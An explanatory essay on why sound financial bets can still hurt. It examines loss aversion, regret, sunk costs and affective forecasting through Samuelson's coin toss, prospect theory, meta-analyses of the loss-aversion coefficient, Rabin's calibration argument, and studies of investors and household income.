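# Loss, regret and sunk costs: why sound financial decisions can still hurt, and whether the hurt is irrational

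## A sound decision and a bad result

Loss aversion, regret and the sunk-cost effect are three ways people respond to losing money or to the prospect of losing it. Psychologists and economists have studied all three in experiments and market records. Both groups, along with philosophers, disagree about whether these responses are mistakes. The question is hardest to settle when someone weighed the odds, took a good risk, lost, and feels bad about it.

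A coin toss can show how a sound decision leads to a bad result. A player wins £200 if the coin lands her way and loses £100 if it doesn't. The *expected value* of a bet is its average result, with each outcome weighted by its probability. Here it is ½ × £200 − ½ × £100 = +£50. No single toss pays £50, though. The player either wins £200 or loses £100, and her chance of losing is one half however careful she is.

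In *Risk and Uncertainty*, a short 1963 paper, the economist Paul Samuelson describes offering this bet (in dollars) to colleagues over lunch. One of them, a "distinguished scholar", turned it down because, he said, "I would feel the $100 loss more than the $200 gain", but he was willing to take a hundred such bets.

### What repetition changes

Arithmetic supports the colleague's second remark. A player who wins *k* tosses out of *n* finishes with 300*k* − 100*n* pounds, so she loses money overall only if she wins fewer than a third of them. In ten tosses that means three wins or fewer, which happens in 176 of the 1,024 equally likely sequences. In a hundred tosses it means 33 wins or fewer, and the philosopher H. Orri Stefánsson puts the chance of that at 1 in 2,300 in *Is risk aversion irrational?*.

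| Tosses | Expected result | Chance of an overall loss | Worst possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +£50 | 50% | −£100 |
| 10 | +£500 | about 17% | −£1,000 |
| 100 | +£5,000 | about 0.04% | −£10,000 |

(The chance of an overall loss does not fall at every step. It is 1 in 4 for two tosses and 5 in 16 for four, because one win covers a single losing toss but not three.)

Samuelson worried about the worst case, shown in the right-hand column, which grows in proportion to the number of tosses. A run of a hundred losses is extremely unlikely, but he thought a player who minds losing £100 must surely mind losing £10,000. He thought his colleague should instead have asked to split the bet into a hundred tosses at £2 against £1. That package has the same expected value as the single toss, +£50, and the same worst case, −£100, but its chance of an overall loss is 0.04% instead of 50%. The low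 chance of loss depends on the tosses being independent, and a hundred shares that fall together in the same crash are closer to one toss than to a hundred.

Repetition does not remove the individual losses. Someone who plays a hundred times should expect to lose about fifty tosses, and even in ten tosses her chance of never losing is 1 in 1,024. A person who is good at spotting favourable bets will very probably come out ahead over the years, but she will also lose regularly, and each loss may hurt.

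### Utility and the reference point

Expected value counts every pound equally, but people don't value money that way. Kahneman and Tversky (1984), in *Choices, Values, and Frames*, trace the usual correction to the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli, who proposed in 1738 that people weigh the subjective worth of an outcome, and that each extra pound adds slightly less worth than the last. *Expected utility* is the same probability-weighted average, but of what each outcome is worth to the person instead of the amount of money.

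Whether this explains the colleague's refusal depends on how quickly the worth of extra money falls as wealth grows. If worth follows the logarithm of total wealth, a common textbook choice, the player is indifferent to the toss when her wealth *W* satisfies (*W* + 200)(*W* − 100) = *W*², which gives *W* = £200. Anyone who owns more than that, as a professor at MIT presumably did, should accept.

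The colleague gave a different reason anyway, based on a gain and a loss rather than his total wealth. In *The Role of Emotion in Economic Behavior*, Rick and Loewenstein (2008) illustrate the difference with a smaller bet at the same odds. A man with $1 million considers an even chance of winning $20 or losing $10. Under the original form of expected utility theory, he would compare having $1,000,020 with having $999,990. Following the economist Harry Markowitz, they argue that most people simply see a chance to win $20 or lose $10.

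The *reference point* is the level that divides gains from losses. It is often whatever the person has now, but expectations can move it. Rick and Loewenstein point out that an employee who expected a $10,000 raise and gets $5,000 will probably count the raise as a loss. A loss can weigh more than an equal gain, which Kahneman and Tversky named *loss aversion*. The *loss aversion coefficient*, written λ, is the weight of a loss divided by the weight of an equal gain. For a player who otherwise values every pound equally, the coin toss is worth ½ × 200 − ½ × λ × 100, which is zero when λ is 2. If her λ is above 2, she refuses the toss.

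### A share that falls

The remaining terms are easier to see in an investment held over time. Rick and Loewenstein describe an investor, Laura, who is deciding whether to buy a stock and imagines how she would feel if it rose or fell. Suppose she puts £1,000 into the shares instead of an index fund. The shares peak at £1,300 in the summer but are worth £800 after a year, when the same money in the fund would have been worth £1,100. Laura has lost £200 if her reference point is the purchase price and £500 if it is the summer peak.

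A *sunk cost* is a past cost that no available choice can recover. Laura paid £1,000 for her shares and can sell them for £800, so her sunk cost is £200. *On the Low Reliability of Sunk Cost Vignettes* restates the standard economic rule that people should ignore sunk costs and weigh only future costs and benefits. Under this rule, Laura would compare what £800 is likely to earn in these shares with what it is likely to earn elsewhere, and would consider the price she paid only if it affected her taxes.

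The *sunk-cost effect* is the observed tendency of people to continue with something more often because they have spent more on it. The term leaves open whether continuing is a mistake. Kahneman and Tversky discuss the economist Richard Thaler's example of a man who pays his tennis club's membership fee, develops tennis elbow, and keeps playing in agony so as not to waste the money. They suggest that while he plays, he can regard the fee as the cost of his tennis. If he stops, he has to regard it as a dead loss, which may be worse for him than the pain. This is a guess about one imaginary man, but it shows how the behaviour could serve a purpose.

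Laura may also feel regret or disappointment, which people tend not to distinguish in everyday speech. *Regret* is the pain of comparing what happened with what another choice would have brought. Laura has £800 and would have had £1,100 in the fund. *Disappointment* comes from comparing what happened with what the same choice might have brought, such as the £1,300 or more she would have if the company had continued to do as well as it did in the summer. A player who loses the coin toss is £100 worse off than if she had declined, which she may regret, and £300 worse off than if the coin had landed the other way, which may disappoint her. A player who declines and then sees the coin land her way may regret missing the £200, but she has no reason to be disappointed, because declining pays nothing whichever side comes up.

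A decision can also disappoint without giving cause for regret. In *Emotional Reactions to the Outcomes of Decisions*, Zeelenberg, van Dijk and colleagues (1998) give the example of an option that pays $25 when it was more likely to pay $50 or $100. The result is disappointing, but there is no reason to regret the choice if the rejected option would have paid nothing. They also tested the distinction by asking 130 students to recall an event they had either regretted or found disappointing, and then to imagine how it could have been undone. Students recalling a regret mostly changed their own actions, while those recalling a disappointment mostly changed something about the situation.

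### Three questions that run together

After a loss, people tend to treat three questions as one, though each needs its own evidence: whether the choice was good, whether the loss hurts, and whether the hurt changes the next choice.

Decision analysts regard it as elementary that a sound decision can have a bad result. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, quote the psychologist Ward Edwards: "A good decision cannot guarantee a good outcome." Edwards argued that every real decision is a bet, and that its quality depends on the stakes and the odds at the time. Baron and Hershey went on to show that people rate a decision lower when it turns out badly, even when they know the odds. *Advancing the Art and Science of Decision-Making* (National Academies, 2026) gives the same advice as Edwards and borrows from poker, where players use "resulting" as a term of disapproval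 for judging a play by how the hand came out.

The guide's account of the poker player's rule is slightly wrong, though. It describes the correct decision as the one with the highest probability of winning, even if that is only 51%, which leaves out the stakes. Samuelson had already considered this rule and offered the counterexample of a 51% chance of winning a million dollars against a 49% chance of losing a million. Few people could afford to accept that bet, and even fewer would. The rule also gives no reason to accept the coin toss, which wins exactly half the time. The toss is attractive because the win is twice the size of the loss.

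The loss can hurt, but that experience doesn't cast doubt on the choice. For example, Laura can be right that she chose well and still be miserable in December.

The third question is about behaviour, which seems to depend on the kind of hurt. *On bad decisions and disconfirmed expectancies* (Zeelenberg, van Dijk and colleagues, 2000) reviews a study in which people recalled an experience of either regret or disappointment and rated it on a nine-point scale. The urge to kick oneself averaged 7.1 for regret and 5.2 for disappointment, while feeling powerless averaged 5.8 for regret and 7.1 for disappointment. Similarly, dissatisfied customers who regretted their choice of firm switched to another, while those who were disappointed complained and told other people about it.

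The same review covers a bargaining experiment. Each participant offered a stranger a share of a sum of money, knowing that if the stranger refused, neither would get anything. Afterwards the participants learned how much less they could have offered. Those who had overpaid by 10 guilders felt more regret than those who had overpaid by 2, and offered less to a new partner in the next round. The difference between the groups disappeared once the researchers adjusted for regret, and they concluded that regret had caused the lower offers. They may be right, but the information that caused the regret also taught participants something about how little strangers will accept, and a person who learned that might offer less next time without feeling any regret.

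Feelings can also affect a choice before there is any result to regret. *Risk as Feelings* (Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues, 2001) distinguishes the emotions a person expects to have later from those she has while choosing, such as dread. She can weigh an expected emotion as one more consequence of her choice. Dread can push her away from a risk that she herself judges to be worth taking, and Loewenstein and colleagues argue that when feeling and judgement conflict, people often follow the feeling. So if Laura refuses the next good investment, she may have decided that it isn't worth the misery of another possible loss, or she may just be frightened, and an observer couldn't tell which from the refusal alone.

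### Utility in choice and utility in experience

Whether such a refusal is rational depends on what "utility" means. *Back to Bentham?* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997) distinguishes *decision utility*, the weight an outcome receives in a choice, from *experienced utility*, how good or bad the outcome feels as it happens. The paper gives the example of a patient with profound amnesia who has two toasters, one of which gives him an electric shock. Since he never remembers the shock, he is indifferent between the toasters every morning, so their decision utilities are equal even though the one that shocks him has lower experienced utility.

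People with normal memories can make a similar mistake. In one experiment that Kahneman and colleagues describe, 32 participants held a hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. In another trial, they did the same and then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed by one degree, which was still unpleasant but less so for most of them. When asked which trial to repeat, 69% chose the longer one, accepting extra pain for nothing. The researchers argue that people choose between memories, and that a memory reflects the worst moment and the end of an episode but largely neglects how long it lasted. The samples were small, and the researchers note that the episodes were brief and that participants only had to endure them. The experiment is also very different from investing. Still, one clear case is enough to refute the idea that people always choose what will feel best.

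Samuelson's colleague mixed the two kinds of utility. His refusal is evidence of decision utility, since the possible loss outweighed the possible gain in his choice. His explanation, that he would *feel* the loss more, is a forecast of experienced utility. Refusing spared him real pain if that forecast was right, but if the loss would have bothered him much less than he supposed, he gave up $50 of expected value to avoid pain he mostly would not have felt. Such forecasts warrant caution because, according to Kahneman and Sugden (2005) in *Experienced utility as a standard of policy evaluation*, people systematically misjudge their future feelings, partly because they underestimate how far they will adapt.

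Two positions follow, and the evidence has to be tested against both. On one, loss aversion, regret and attention to sunk costs are errors. They lead people to refuse good bets and to keep bad investments, and a clear-headed person would get rid of them. Stefánsson describes how some economists have drawn support for this from a theorem of Samuelson's. Suppose a person would refuse the single toss at any level of wealth she might reach along the way. Then she would refuse the hundredth toss whatever had happened in the first ninety-nine; knowing that, she would refuse the ninety-ninth, and so on back to the start. If she maximises expected utility, she cannot refuse one toss and accept a hundred. But a hundred tosses are obviously worth taking, so, these economists conclude, it must be irrational to refuse one. (Samuelson did not draw that conclusion himself.)

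According to the other position, these reactions are reasonable concerns about how a person's life will go. A loss that hurts is bad, and a person may count it as bad. Stefánsson argues that the proof against refusing the toss assumes what it needs to prove. It relies on the principle that if a person would reject another bet whatever the outcome of the earlier ones, she should prefer the package without it. Someone who cares about the risk of the whole package has good reason to deny this principle, because another bet can look unattractive at every possible balance and still make an overall loss less likely. Kahneman and Tversky also leave room for this position. They write that if regret and frustration count as legitimate consequences of a choice, preferences that take account of them are not easily dismissed as errors, though they add that such feelings may change once the person thinks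 about them. Kahneman and colleagues say that their analysis of measured experience applies only where someone has first made a separate value judgement that experience is what should count.

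## Taking or refusing the bet: how heavily losses weigh in choice

Under the simple formula, a player should refuse an even chance of winning £200 or losing £100 only if her λ is above 2. Some published estimates of λ are above 2 and others are below it. Whether most people would refuse the bet depends on which estimates are right, and on whether one number can describe most people.

### The value function

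The coefficient λ belongs to prospect theory, a general account of choice under risk. Kahneman and Tversky introduced the theory in *Prospect Theory* (1979), and Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, gave it the form most researchers now use. It assigns a value *v* to each amount *x* that a person might win or lose:

*v*(*x*) = *x*^α if *x* is zero or more

*v*(*x*) = −λ(−*x*)^β if *x* is below zero

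The amount *x* is a change from the reference point, so the toss is +200 or −100 whatever the player's wealth.

The exponents α (for gains) and β (for losses) set how quickly each extra pound matters less as the amount grows. At 1, every pound counts the same, but below 1, the second £100 counts for less than the first, which makes people cautious about gains and more willing to gamble over losses. Lejarraga and Hertwig (2022), in *Three theories of choice and their psychology of losses*, recall two problems from the 1979 paper. Given a choice between 3,000 for certain and an 80% chance of 4,000, 80% of participants took the certain gain. When the choice was between losing 3,000 for certain and an 80% chance of losing 4,000, 92% gambled.

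λ multiplies losses only. It puts a bend in the function at zero, so that value falls more steeply just below the reference point than it rises just above it.

Take λ = 2.25, the median in the 1992 study, and set both exponents to 1 so that there is no curvature. The toss is then worth

½ × 200 − ½ × 2.25 × 100 = 100 − 112.5 = −12.5.

Declining is worth zero, so she declines.

The full theory also replaces each probability with a *decision weight*, because people tend to overweight small probabilities and underweight moderate and large ones. With Tversky and Kahneman's median estimates, an even chance counts as about 0.42 for a gain and 0.45 for a loss. Their median exponent was 0.88, which makes £200 worth only 1.84 times as much as £100. Both adjustments make the toss less attractive, and together they lower the λ at which a player starts refusing it from 2 to about 1.7.

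### Where the estimates come from

The figure of 2.25 comes from 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford. Each received a flat $25 for three one-hour sessions at a computer, choosing between bets and sure amounts, so their choices didn't affect what they earned. Tversky and Kahneman thought this made little difference, based on earlier comparisons of paid and unpaid participants. In some questions, the loss stayed fixed and the gain varied. To risk $100 on an even chance, the median student required a possible gain of $202, so about half would have turned down $200. The ratio of gain to loss was 2.44 when the loss was $25 and 1.87 when it was $150.

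The famous estimate of 2.25 comes from a small sample of students. In *Meta-Analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss-Aversion*, Brown, Imai and colleagues (2021) point out that the 1992 paper gave no measure of how much the students varied, and that economists were still using 2.25 in models of financial markets almost thirty years later. They gathered 607 estimates from 150 articles. In the published version, Brown and colleagues (2024) put the mean at 1.955, with a 95% probability that the true value lies between 1.820 and 2.102. In an earlier study, *A Meta-Analysis of Loss Aversion in Risky Contexts*, Walasek, Mullett and Stewart (2018) estimated 1.31.

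| Estimate | λ | Value of the toss, without curvature |
|---|---|---|
| Tversky and Kahneman, median | 2.25 | −12.5 |
| Brown and colleagues, mean | 1.955 | +2.25 |
| Brown and colleagues, median of reported estimates | 1.69 | +15.5 |
| Walasek and colleagues, mean | 1.31 | +34.5 |

The simple formula predicts that the player would refuse the bet at the best-known estimate of λ, but narrowly accept it at the estimate from the largest meta-analysis. With the 1992 curvature and decision weights added, she would refuse even at a λ of 1.955.

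The two meta-analyses differ partly because they cover different studies. Brown and colleagues included every empirical paper they could find that estimated a coefficient of loss aversion, so their data cover stock prices, television game shows and transport surveys as well as laboratory bets. Walasek and colleagues included only published experiments on bets that mix a gain with a loss, and only where they could get the raw data, which left 19 estimates from 17 articles.

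Brown and colleagues mostly used each λ as originally reported, whereas Walasek and colleagues went back to the choices and fitted the same model to all of them. Reported values can be hard to compare because researchers define λ in different ways. If the exponents for gains (α) and losses (β) differ, λ even depends on the unit of currency. With α at 0.88 and β at 0.95, a λ of 2 in pounds becomes about 1.45 in pence for the same choices. Walasek and colleagues avoided this by using the same exponent for gains and losses. Their estimate is cleaner, but it comes from a much narrower set of studies, and nobody has worked out how much of the gap between the two estimates each difference explains.

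Averages of λ can also mislead, because λ is a ratio. Zeif and Yechiam (2022), in *Loss aversion (simply) does not materialize for smaller losses*, give the example of one person who weighs losses twice as heavily as gains and another who does the reverse. The two coefficients are 2 and 0.5, and their mean is 1.25, which looks like loss aversion even though the two people's opposite weightings cancel out.

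### Small stakes and the choice of bets

Some researchers suspect that part of the effect comes from the bets experimenters offer. In *On the descriptive value of loss aversion in decisions under risk*, Ert and Erev list six features of experiments that make loss-averse choices more likely. These include high stakes, a safe option presented as the status quo, and very attractive bets elsewhere in the series that make the others look poor.

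In *Moderating Loss Aversion*, Mrkva, Johnson and colleagues (2019) sought to answer critics of this sort with much larger and more varied samples, 17,720 people in all. In four surveys of American households, they asked whether people would make an investment with an even chance of winning $100 or losing some smaller or equal amount. Only 25% accepted when the loss was $50, the same bet as the recurring toss at half the stakes. The first survey used smaller sums, and only 14% would risk $15 to win $20. Millionaires were about as reluctant, with 22% of those who saw the $100 version willing to risk $50, so poverty can't be the reason.

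Zeif and Yechiam thought the format was to blame. On the $100 list, the possible losses were $10, $25, $50 and $100, none larger than the $100 gain. Mrkva and colleagues calculated λ by dividing the gain by the smallest loss a person refused. Someone who picked a stopping point on this list at random would have an average λ of 3.47 and so appear severely loss averse. The losses also rose from one question to the next, which may have encouraged people to treat the list as a single multiple-choice question and pick the best bargain.

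They first repeated the original questions and got similar results. Only 22.8% of their online participants would take an even chance of winning or losing $6. Then they centred the possible losses on the $6 gain ($4, $5, $6, $7 and $8) and shuffled the order, and 50.7% took the same bet. The mean λ was 0.92.

The size of the stakes still mattered after these changes. In one of the later studies, 63.8% of participants accepted an even bet at $10, 49.8% at $20 and 34.5% at $40. In another, 33.5% accepted one at $100. Zeif and Yechiam put the mean λ at 1.16 for losses averaging $40 and at 1.54 for losses averaging $100. On their figures, a player would probably accept the £200 toss but still weigh the £100 loss more heavily than an equal gain. The increase in λ is hard to reconcile with the standard value function, in which λ is constant. It is also the opposite of the 1992 study's result, where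 the ratio fell as the loss grew.

All but one of the bet-taking studies used hypothetical bets. In the exception, Zeif and Yechiam paid out on one of the bets, and 68.5% of participants took the even chance at $6. But the researchers had first put $8 into each participant's account, enough to cover the worst loss. Losing money one has just been given may not be much like losing wages.

Experiments by Walasek and Stewart isolate the effect of the range of gains and losses people see. They showed people a series of even-chance bets, some of which appeared in every version of the series. *Context-Dependent Sensitivity to Losses* gives the example of one of these shared bets, to win or lose $17. In one version, gains ran up to $40 and losses up to $20. A $17 win was then near the middle of the range, while a $17 loss was close to the worst possible, so the bet looked poor. According to Lejarraga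 and Hertwig, people appeared loss averse in this version but not when gains and losses covered the same range, and the effect was small but robust.

Critics replied that it is unfair to compare coefficients estimated from different sets of bets. In *Acceptance of Mixed Gambles Is Sensitive to the Range of Gains* (2021), Walasek, Mullett and Stewart concede that λ doesn't differ between the groups when estimated only from the bets both groups were offered. They add that the groups still accepted those bets at very different rates, which prospect theory doesn't predict, and conclude that λ is not a reliable measure of loss aversion.

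Kahneman, who followed this dispute, told Undark in *Among Social Scientists, a Vigorous Debate Over Loss Aversion* that loss aversion is "not a law of human nature" that must appear in every context. He thought each exception had an explanation, doubted that any experiment could refute the idea, and defended it as useful rather than true. That weakens his defence, because a principle with an explanation ready for every exception doesn't predict much. The work on stakes and ranges is more helpful because it gives some idea of when to expect loss aversion.

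### Loss tolerance among the public

Most of these researchers assume that people in general are loss averse and disagree about how much. Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues (2025), in *Looming Large or Seeming Small?*, found that about half of Americans are not loss averse. They surveyed representative samples of US adults, 3,000 people in all, using real payments. They questioned 2,000 people twice in 2015, about six months apart, and a separate group of 1,000 once in 2020.

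One question in 2020 offered an even chance of winning $10 or losing $12. People could decline at no cost, and the bet lost $1 on average. Among the public, 60% took it, compared with 28% of 437 students at the University of Pittsburgh. Chapman and colleagues had asked 87 economists to predict the results. The economists predicted 31% for the students, which was nearly right, and 30% for the public, which was half the actual share. Only 10% of the economists would have taken the bet themselves, which may be why they underestimated how many of the public would.

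A single choice can't separate λ from the curvature of the value function, so each participant answered 20 questions, which a program chose one at a time based on the earlier answers. Some involved only gains or only losses, which helped to measure curvature, and the rest mixed the two. The program began by assuming an average λ of 2.3, so if 20 questions were too few, the estimates would tend to overstate loss aversion. Even so, 57% of the public had an estimated λ below 1, compared with 32% of the students. A λ below 1 means giving a loss *less* weight than an equal gain, which Chapman and colleagues call *loss tolerance*. With a shorter set of ten questions, used in all three surveys, the researchers classified between 47% and 55% of the public as loss tolerant, compared with 22% and 16% in two student samples.

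Nearly 40% of the public sample accepted at least one even-chance bet whose possible loss was more than double the possible gain, roughly the recurring toss with the gain and loss swapped. A simple liking for gambling doesn't explain this. When Chapman and colleagues offered a choice between $5.90 for certain and an even chance of $15 or nothing, only 39% of the public gambled, compared with 49% of the students.

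Here too the researchers handed out the money that participants could lose, $15 for the longer set of questions. If people had treated it as found money, they would have seen even a "loss" as a smaller gain. Chapman and colleagues tested a model built on that assumption, and it predicted 59% of choices, compared with 74% for the model with zero as the reference point. They also cite an experiment in which people behaved much the same when they stood to lose their own money. This answers the objection fairly well for stakes of ten or fifteen dollars, but it can't show that the same people would be relaxed about losing £100, and Zeif and Yechiam's results suggest that many would not be.

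Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the result either. Among participants who passed all three attention checks, 53% were loss tolerant. With more traditional lists of bets, the share was 54% or 42%, depending on the type of list. Loss tolerance was also moderately stable. Of those classified as loss tolerant in the 2015 survey, 71% were still loss tolerant six months later.

Earlier researchers missed this because many of them studied students and others offered no bets that could reveal it. For example, Chapman and colleagues mention a survey of the general population that reported a median λ of 2.38 using 56 bets, none of which had a negative expected value. Publication bias may also have contributed, since both meta-analyses found signs of some.

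Participants who scored higher on a test of cognitive ability tended to be more loss averse, and this finding bears most directly on whether loss aversion is a mistake. If it were simply a failure of reasoning, people who reason well should show less of it. The test had nine questions involving patterns, rotated shapes and arithmetic problems with a tempting wrong answer. The correlation was modest, at 0.20, but most of it remained after the researchers adjusted for income, education, age, sex and marriage.

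That doesn't make loss aversion good reasoning. The top third on the test accepted 35% of the mixed bets with a negative expected value, while the bottom third accepted 60%. But the top third also accepted fewer of those with a positive expected value, 65% against 74%. Neither group did very well overall. The top third picked the option with the higher expected value 66% of the time, and the bottom third 56%.

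Outside the survey, loss-tolerant people gambled more, kept a larger proportion of their assets in stocks, reported more financial shocks such as unemployment, and had less money. Chapman and colleagues suspect that loss tolerance is a harmful bias, though they can't tell whether it leads people into losses or whether people get used to losses after having many. A λ below 1 doesn't look like the clear-headed alternative to loss aversion.

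These results seem to conflict with those of Mrkva and colleagues, whose surveys also sampled US households. Only about 4% of their respondents would take an even chance of winning or losing $100, and about 5% would at $20. They also found that more educated people were less loss averse, whereas Chapman and colleagues found the opposite. The published abstract of *Moderating Loss Aversion* lists knowledge and experience as reducing loss aversion, but no longer lists education. The surveys differed too much to settle the disagreement. One group asked about imaginary investments from a fixed list, while the other paid out on small bets that changed with each answer. Loss aversion probably varies a great deal between people and is more common when the stakes are large enough to matter to them.

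### Why total wealth can't explain the refusal

Many people refuse the toss. The logarithmic example showed that the falling value of extra money can explain this for a player with less than £200, but not for one with savings. Using a different utility curve doesn't help much. Lejarraga and Hertwig use the square root of total wealth, and for someone with €1,000, losing €100 then lowers utility only 1.05 times as much as gaining €100 would raise it.

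In 2000 the economist Matthew Rabin showed what follows from explaining the refusal by total wealth alone. (Zeif and Yechiam also credit Hansson, who published a similar proof in 1988.) Applied to the recurring bet, the argument assumes that a player cares only about her total wealth, that each pound is worth no more to her than the one before, and that she would refuse the toss however rich she was.

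Her refusal means that the next £200 is worth no more to her than the last £100. The £200 has twice as many pounds, so each is worth at most half as much on average. A pound at the top of this £300 range of wealth is therefore worth at most half as much as a pound at the bottom. She would also refuse the toss if she were richer, so the same holds for the next £300, and the next. By the time she is £3,000 richer, the value of an extra pound has halved at least ten times, to less than a thousandth of what it is to her now.

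Now she is offered an even chance of losing £500 or winning a fortune. If a pound at her present wealth is worth one unit, the first £300 of the prize is worth at most 300 units, the next £300 at most 150, the next at most 75, and so on, so even an infinite prize can't be worth more than 600 units. A pound's value rises as she loses money. Losing the first £300 takes away at least 300 units, and losing the remaining £200 takes away at least two units per pound, which makes at least 700 in total. So she must refuse the bet even if the prize is a billion pounds, which hardly anyone would do.

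Even if she refused the toss only until she was £6,000 richer, and valued every pound beyond that equally, she would still have to turn down an even chance of winning £100 million or losing £500.

The usual reply is that utility need not depend on total wealth. Expected utility is a rule for combining outcomes, and those outcomes need not be levels of wealth. If they are gains and losses, as in prospect theory, the bend in the value function moves with the reference point. A player can then refuse the toss at every level of wealth without an extra pound becoming worthless to her when she is rich. Her preferences are ordinary. With a λ of 2.25 and no curvature, she refuses to risk £100 to win £200 but would risk it to win £226, and she would risk £500 to win anything above £1,125.

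Loss aversion can't be the whole answer to Rabin, though. Chapman and colleagues object that some replies attribute all caution over small sums to the way people weigh gains against losses, which can't be right if half the public is loss tolerant. In their own question, most people preferred a sure $5.90 to an even chance of $15. Neither option involved a loss, so λ can't explain the choice, and total wealth can't plausibly explain it either. Prospect theory can, but only narrowly, and only with its decision weights. On the 1992 figures, the bet is worth about 4.6 and the sure amount about 4.8, but the bet would be worth 5.4 if the probability of one half were left unadjusted.

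A drawback of the reply to Rabin is that a player who values changes rather than final wealth may choose differently between the same two final bank balances depending on how they are described. Tversky and Kahneman accept this as a fact about people, and offer their theory as a description of choice, not as advice. So a player can refuse the toss without committing herself to absurd conclusions about large sums, but that alone doesn't make her refusal wise, since λ measures decision utility, not how much the loss would hurt.

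## Predicting how a loss will feel

When Samuelson's colleague said he would feel the loss more than the gain, he was making an *affective forecast*, a prediction of his own future feelings. The Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting* (2022) explains that people usually know whether an event will feel good or bad but overestimate how strong the feeling will be. Wilson and Gilbert (2005) call this the *impact bias*, a term that also covers overestimating how long feelings will last.

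Exaggerating her future feelings wouldn't by itself distort a player's decision about the toss. If she expects both the pain of a loss and the pleasure of a gain to be twice as strong as they will be, the ratio between them, λ, is still right. Her λ is too high only if she exaggerates losses more than gains.

### Two gambling experiments

Kermer, Driver-Linn and colleagues (2006), in *Loss Aversion Is an Affective Forecasting Error*, tested how accurately people predict the feeling of a loss. In their first experiment, players guessed which of the four card suits a computer would rank top. They won 50 cents if their suit came first and 25 cents if it came second, and lost 25 cents if it came third and 50 cents if it came fourth. These amounts doubled after the 25th of 44 rounds. Each player started with $5 and was randomly assigned to finish $4 ahead or $4 behind. The players then rated their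 happiness every 30 seconds for two minutes. Other participants watched the computer play a winning or losing game and predicted how they would have felt.

At three of the four time points, people who watched a losing game predicted a bigger change in mood than those who watched a winning one. Among those who played, winners were no happier than losers. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because only about 25 people played, and if winning $4 and losing $4 left them feeling much the same, the experiment can't show which feels stronger.

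The second experiment was better designed, because the same people predicted their feelings and experienced the result. Each of 51 students received $5 and learned that a coin toss would win them another $5 or cost them $3. In a separate group of 21 people, 16 had been unwilling to take that bet, although its expected value is +$1. Before the toss, the students rated how happy, pleased, disappointed and sad they felt, and predicted how they would feel just after it and ten minutes later. They then rated their actual feelings at both times.

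The students expected losing $3 to affect them more than winning $5. Those who lost were happier than they had predicted, both immediately and ten minutes later, while those who won felt about as happy as they had predicted. Overestimating the effect of losses but not of gains can make a good bet look bad.

Kermer and colleagues also asked 27 of the students what they expected to be thinking about ten minutes after the toss, and later asked what they had been thinking about. Among the dozen or so who lost, about 63% predicted disappointment but only 29% reported it. About 42% predicted that they would think about the $2 they still had from the original $5, and 75% later said they had. The researchers argue that people quickly explain a loss away without noticing that they do, so they don't allow for this in their forecasts.

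One objection is that the researchers supplied the consolation themselves, since a student can say "at least I have $2" only because someone has just given her $5. Kermer and colleagues accept that this made the loss easy to explain away, but reply that the students knew about the $5 all along and still didn't foresee how they would use it to console themselves. This is a fair reply about forecasting, but it doesn't show that someone who loses £100 of her own savings will find as good a consolation. The researchers also allow that large losses may hurt more than equal gains please, and claim only that people would still overestimate how much those losses hurt.

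### Investors in a volatile market

In *Financial Loss Aversion Illusion*, Merkle (2020) studied this question among investors with their own money at stake. Barclays Stockbrokers, a large UK broker, invited 19,251 clients to a survey held every three months between 2008 and 2010, and 617 took part at least once. Participants were mostly men, and the average age was 51. In each round, they rated the return they expected from their portfolio over the next three months and its return over the past three months on a seven-point scale from "extremely bad" to "extremely good". They also gave both returns as percentages.

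Merkle then estimated how steeply the ratings changed with returns, using separate slopes for losses and gains. λ is the slope for losses divided by the slope for gains. In the simplest version, an expected fall of ten percentage points lowered the rating by 0.75 points and an expected rise of ten raised it by 0.35, a ratio of 2.1. For past returns, the changes were 0.67 and 0.52, a ratio of 1.3. Across several versions, λ was about 2.2 for expected returns and about 1.2 for experienced ones.

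The difference is enough to reverse the decision about the toss. Using the forecast, it is worth

½ × 200 − ½ × 2.2 × 100 = −10,

and using the experience, it is worth

½ × 200 − ½ × 1.2 × 100 = +40.

The estimate for forecasts is less reliable than the one for experience. Only 173 of the 2,108 forecasts were negative, because few people hold a portfolio they expect to fall. If the investors who made those forecasts were also unusually sensitive to losses, their answers would have inflated λ. Merkle also had to estimate λ for the investors as a group, so he couldn't compare each person's forecast with their own experience. In the simplest version, the 95% confidence intervals overlap, at 1.40 to 2.82 for forecasts and 0.90 to 1.66 for experience.

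It is also unclear whether losses felt milder or gains felt better than the investors expected. In the raw ratings, most of the change in λ comes from a steeper slope for gains. But investors used more of the scale when they rated past returns, and once Merkle adjusted for this, most of the change came from a shallower slope for losses.

It is also unclear whether rating returns as good or bad measures a feeling. Merkle checked this with a separate UK sample and found that such ratings correlated at 0.76 with answers to a direct question about happiness. In that sample, λ was 3.99 for forecasts and 1.99 for experience. The experienced figure was again about half the forecast, but it was much higher than 1.2 and makes the toss worth only +0.5. So the evidence that investors overestimate the relative weight of losses is stronger than the evidence for any particular value of λ in experience.

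The forecasts may also have affected how people invested. Investors with safer portfolios had a forecast λ of almost 3, and those with riskier portfolios had one below 2, but the difference was not statistically significant. Past losses had felt no worse to the cautious investors than to the others. Merkle regards loss aversion as a legitimate preference, but thinks many investors would accept more risk if they knew how losses would actually feel.

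### Falls in income

The evidence from household income surveys is less comforting. *Money, Well-Being, and Loss Aversion* (Boyce, Wood and colleagues, 2013) followed 28,723 people in Germany and 20,570 in the UK for about a decade and compared changes in their household income with changes in their well-being.

Boyce and colleagues used the logarithm of income, in which halving and doubling are equal and opposite changes, to separate loss aversion from the falling value of extra money. They then estimated the effects of rises and falls in income separately, adjusting for changes in health, employment and family.

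In Germany, a rise in income of one log unit (a multiple of about 2.7) went with an increase in life satisfaction of 0.05 standard deviations, while the equivalent fall went with a decrease of 0.11, about twice as much. After those adjustments, a household that lost almost two-thirds of its income reported a drop of only about 0.2 points on a scale from 0 to 10. The difference between losses and gains was proportionally greater for smaller changes, because any fall in income, whatever its size, lowered satisfaction slightly. By the same estimates, losing a tenth of one's income lowers satisfaction more than four times as much as getting it back raises it, but both changes are tiny.

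The UK survey measured psychological distress instead. Falls in income were linked to slightly more distress, but rises were not reliably linked to less after the researchers' adjustments.

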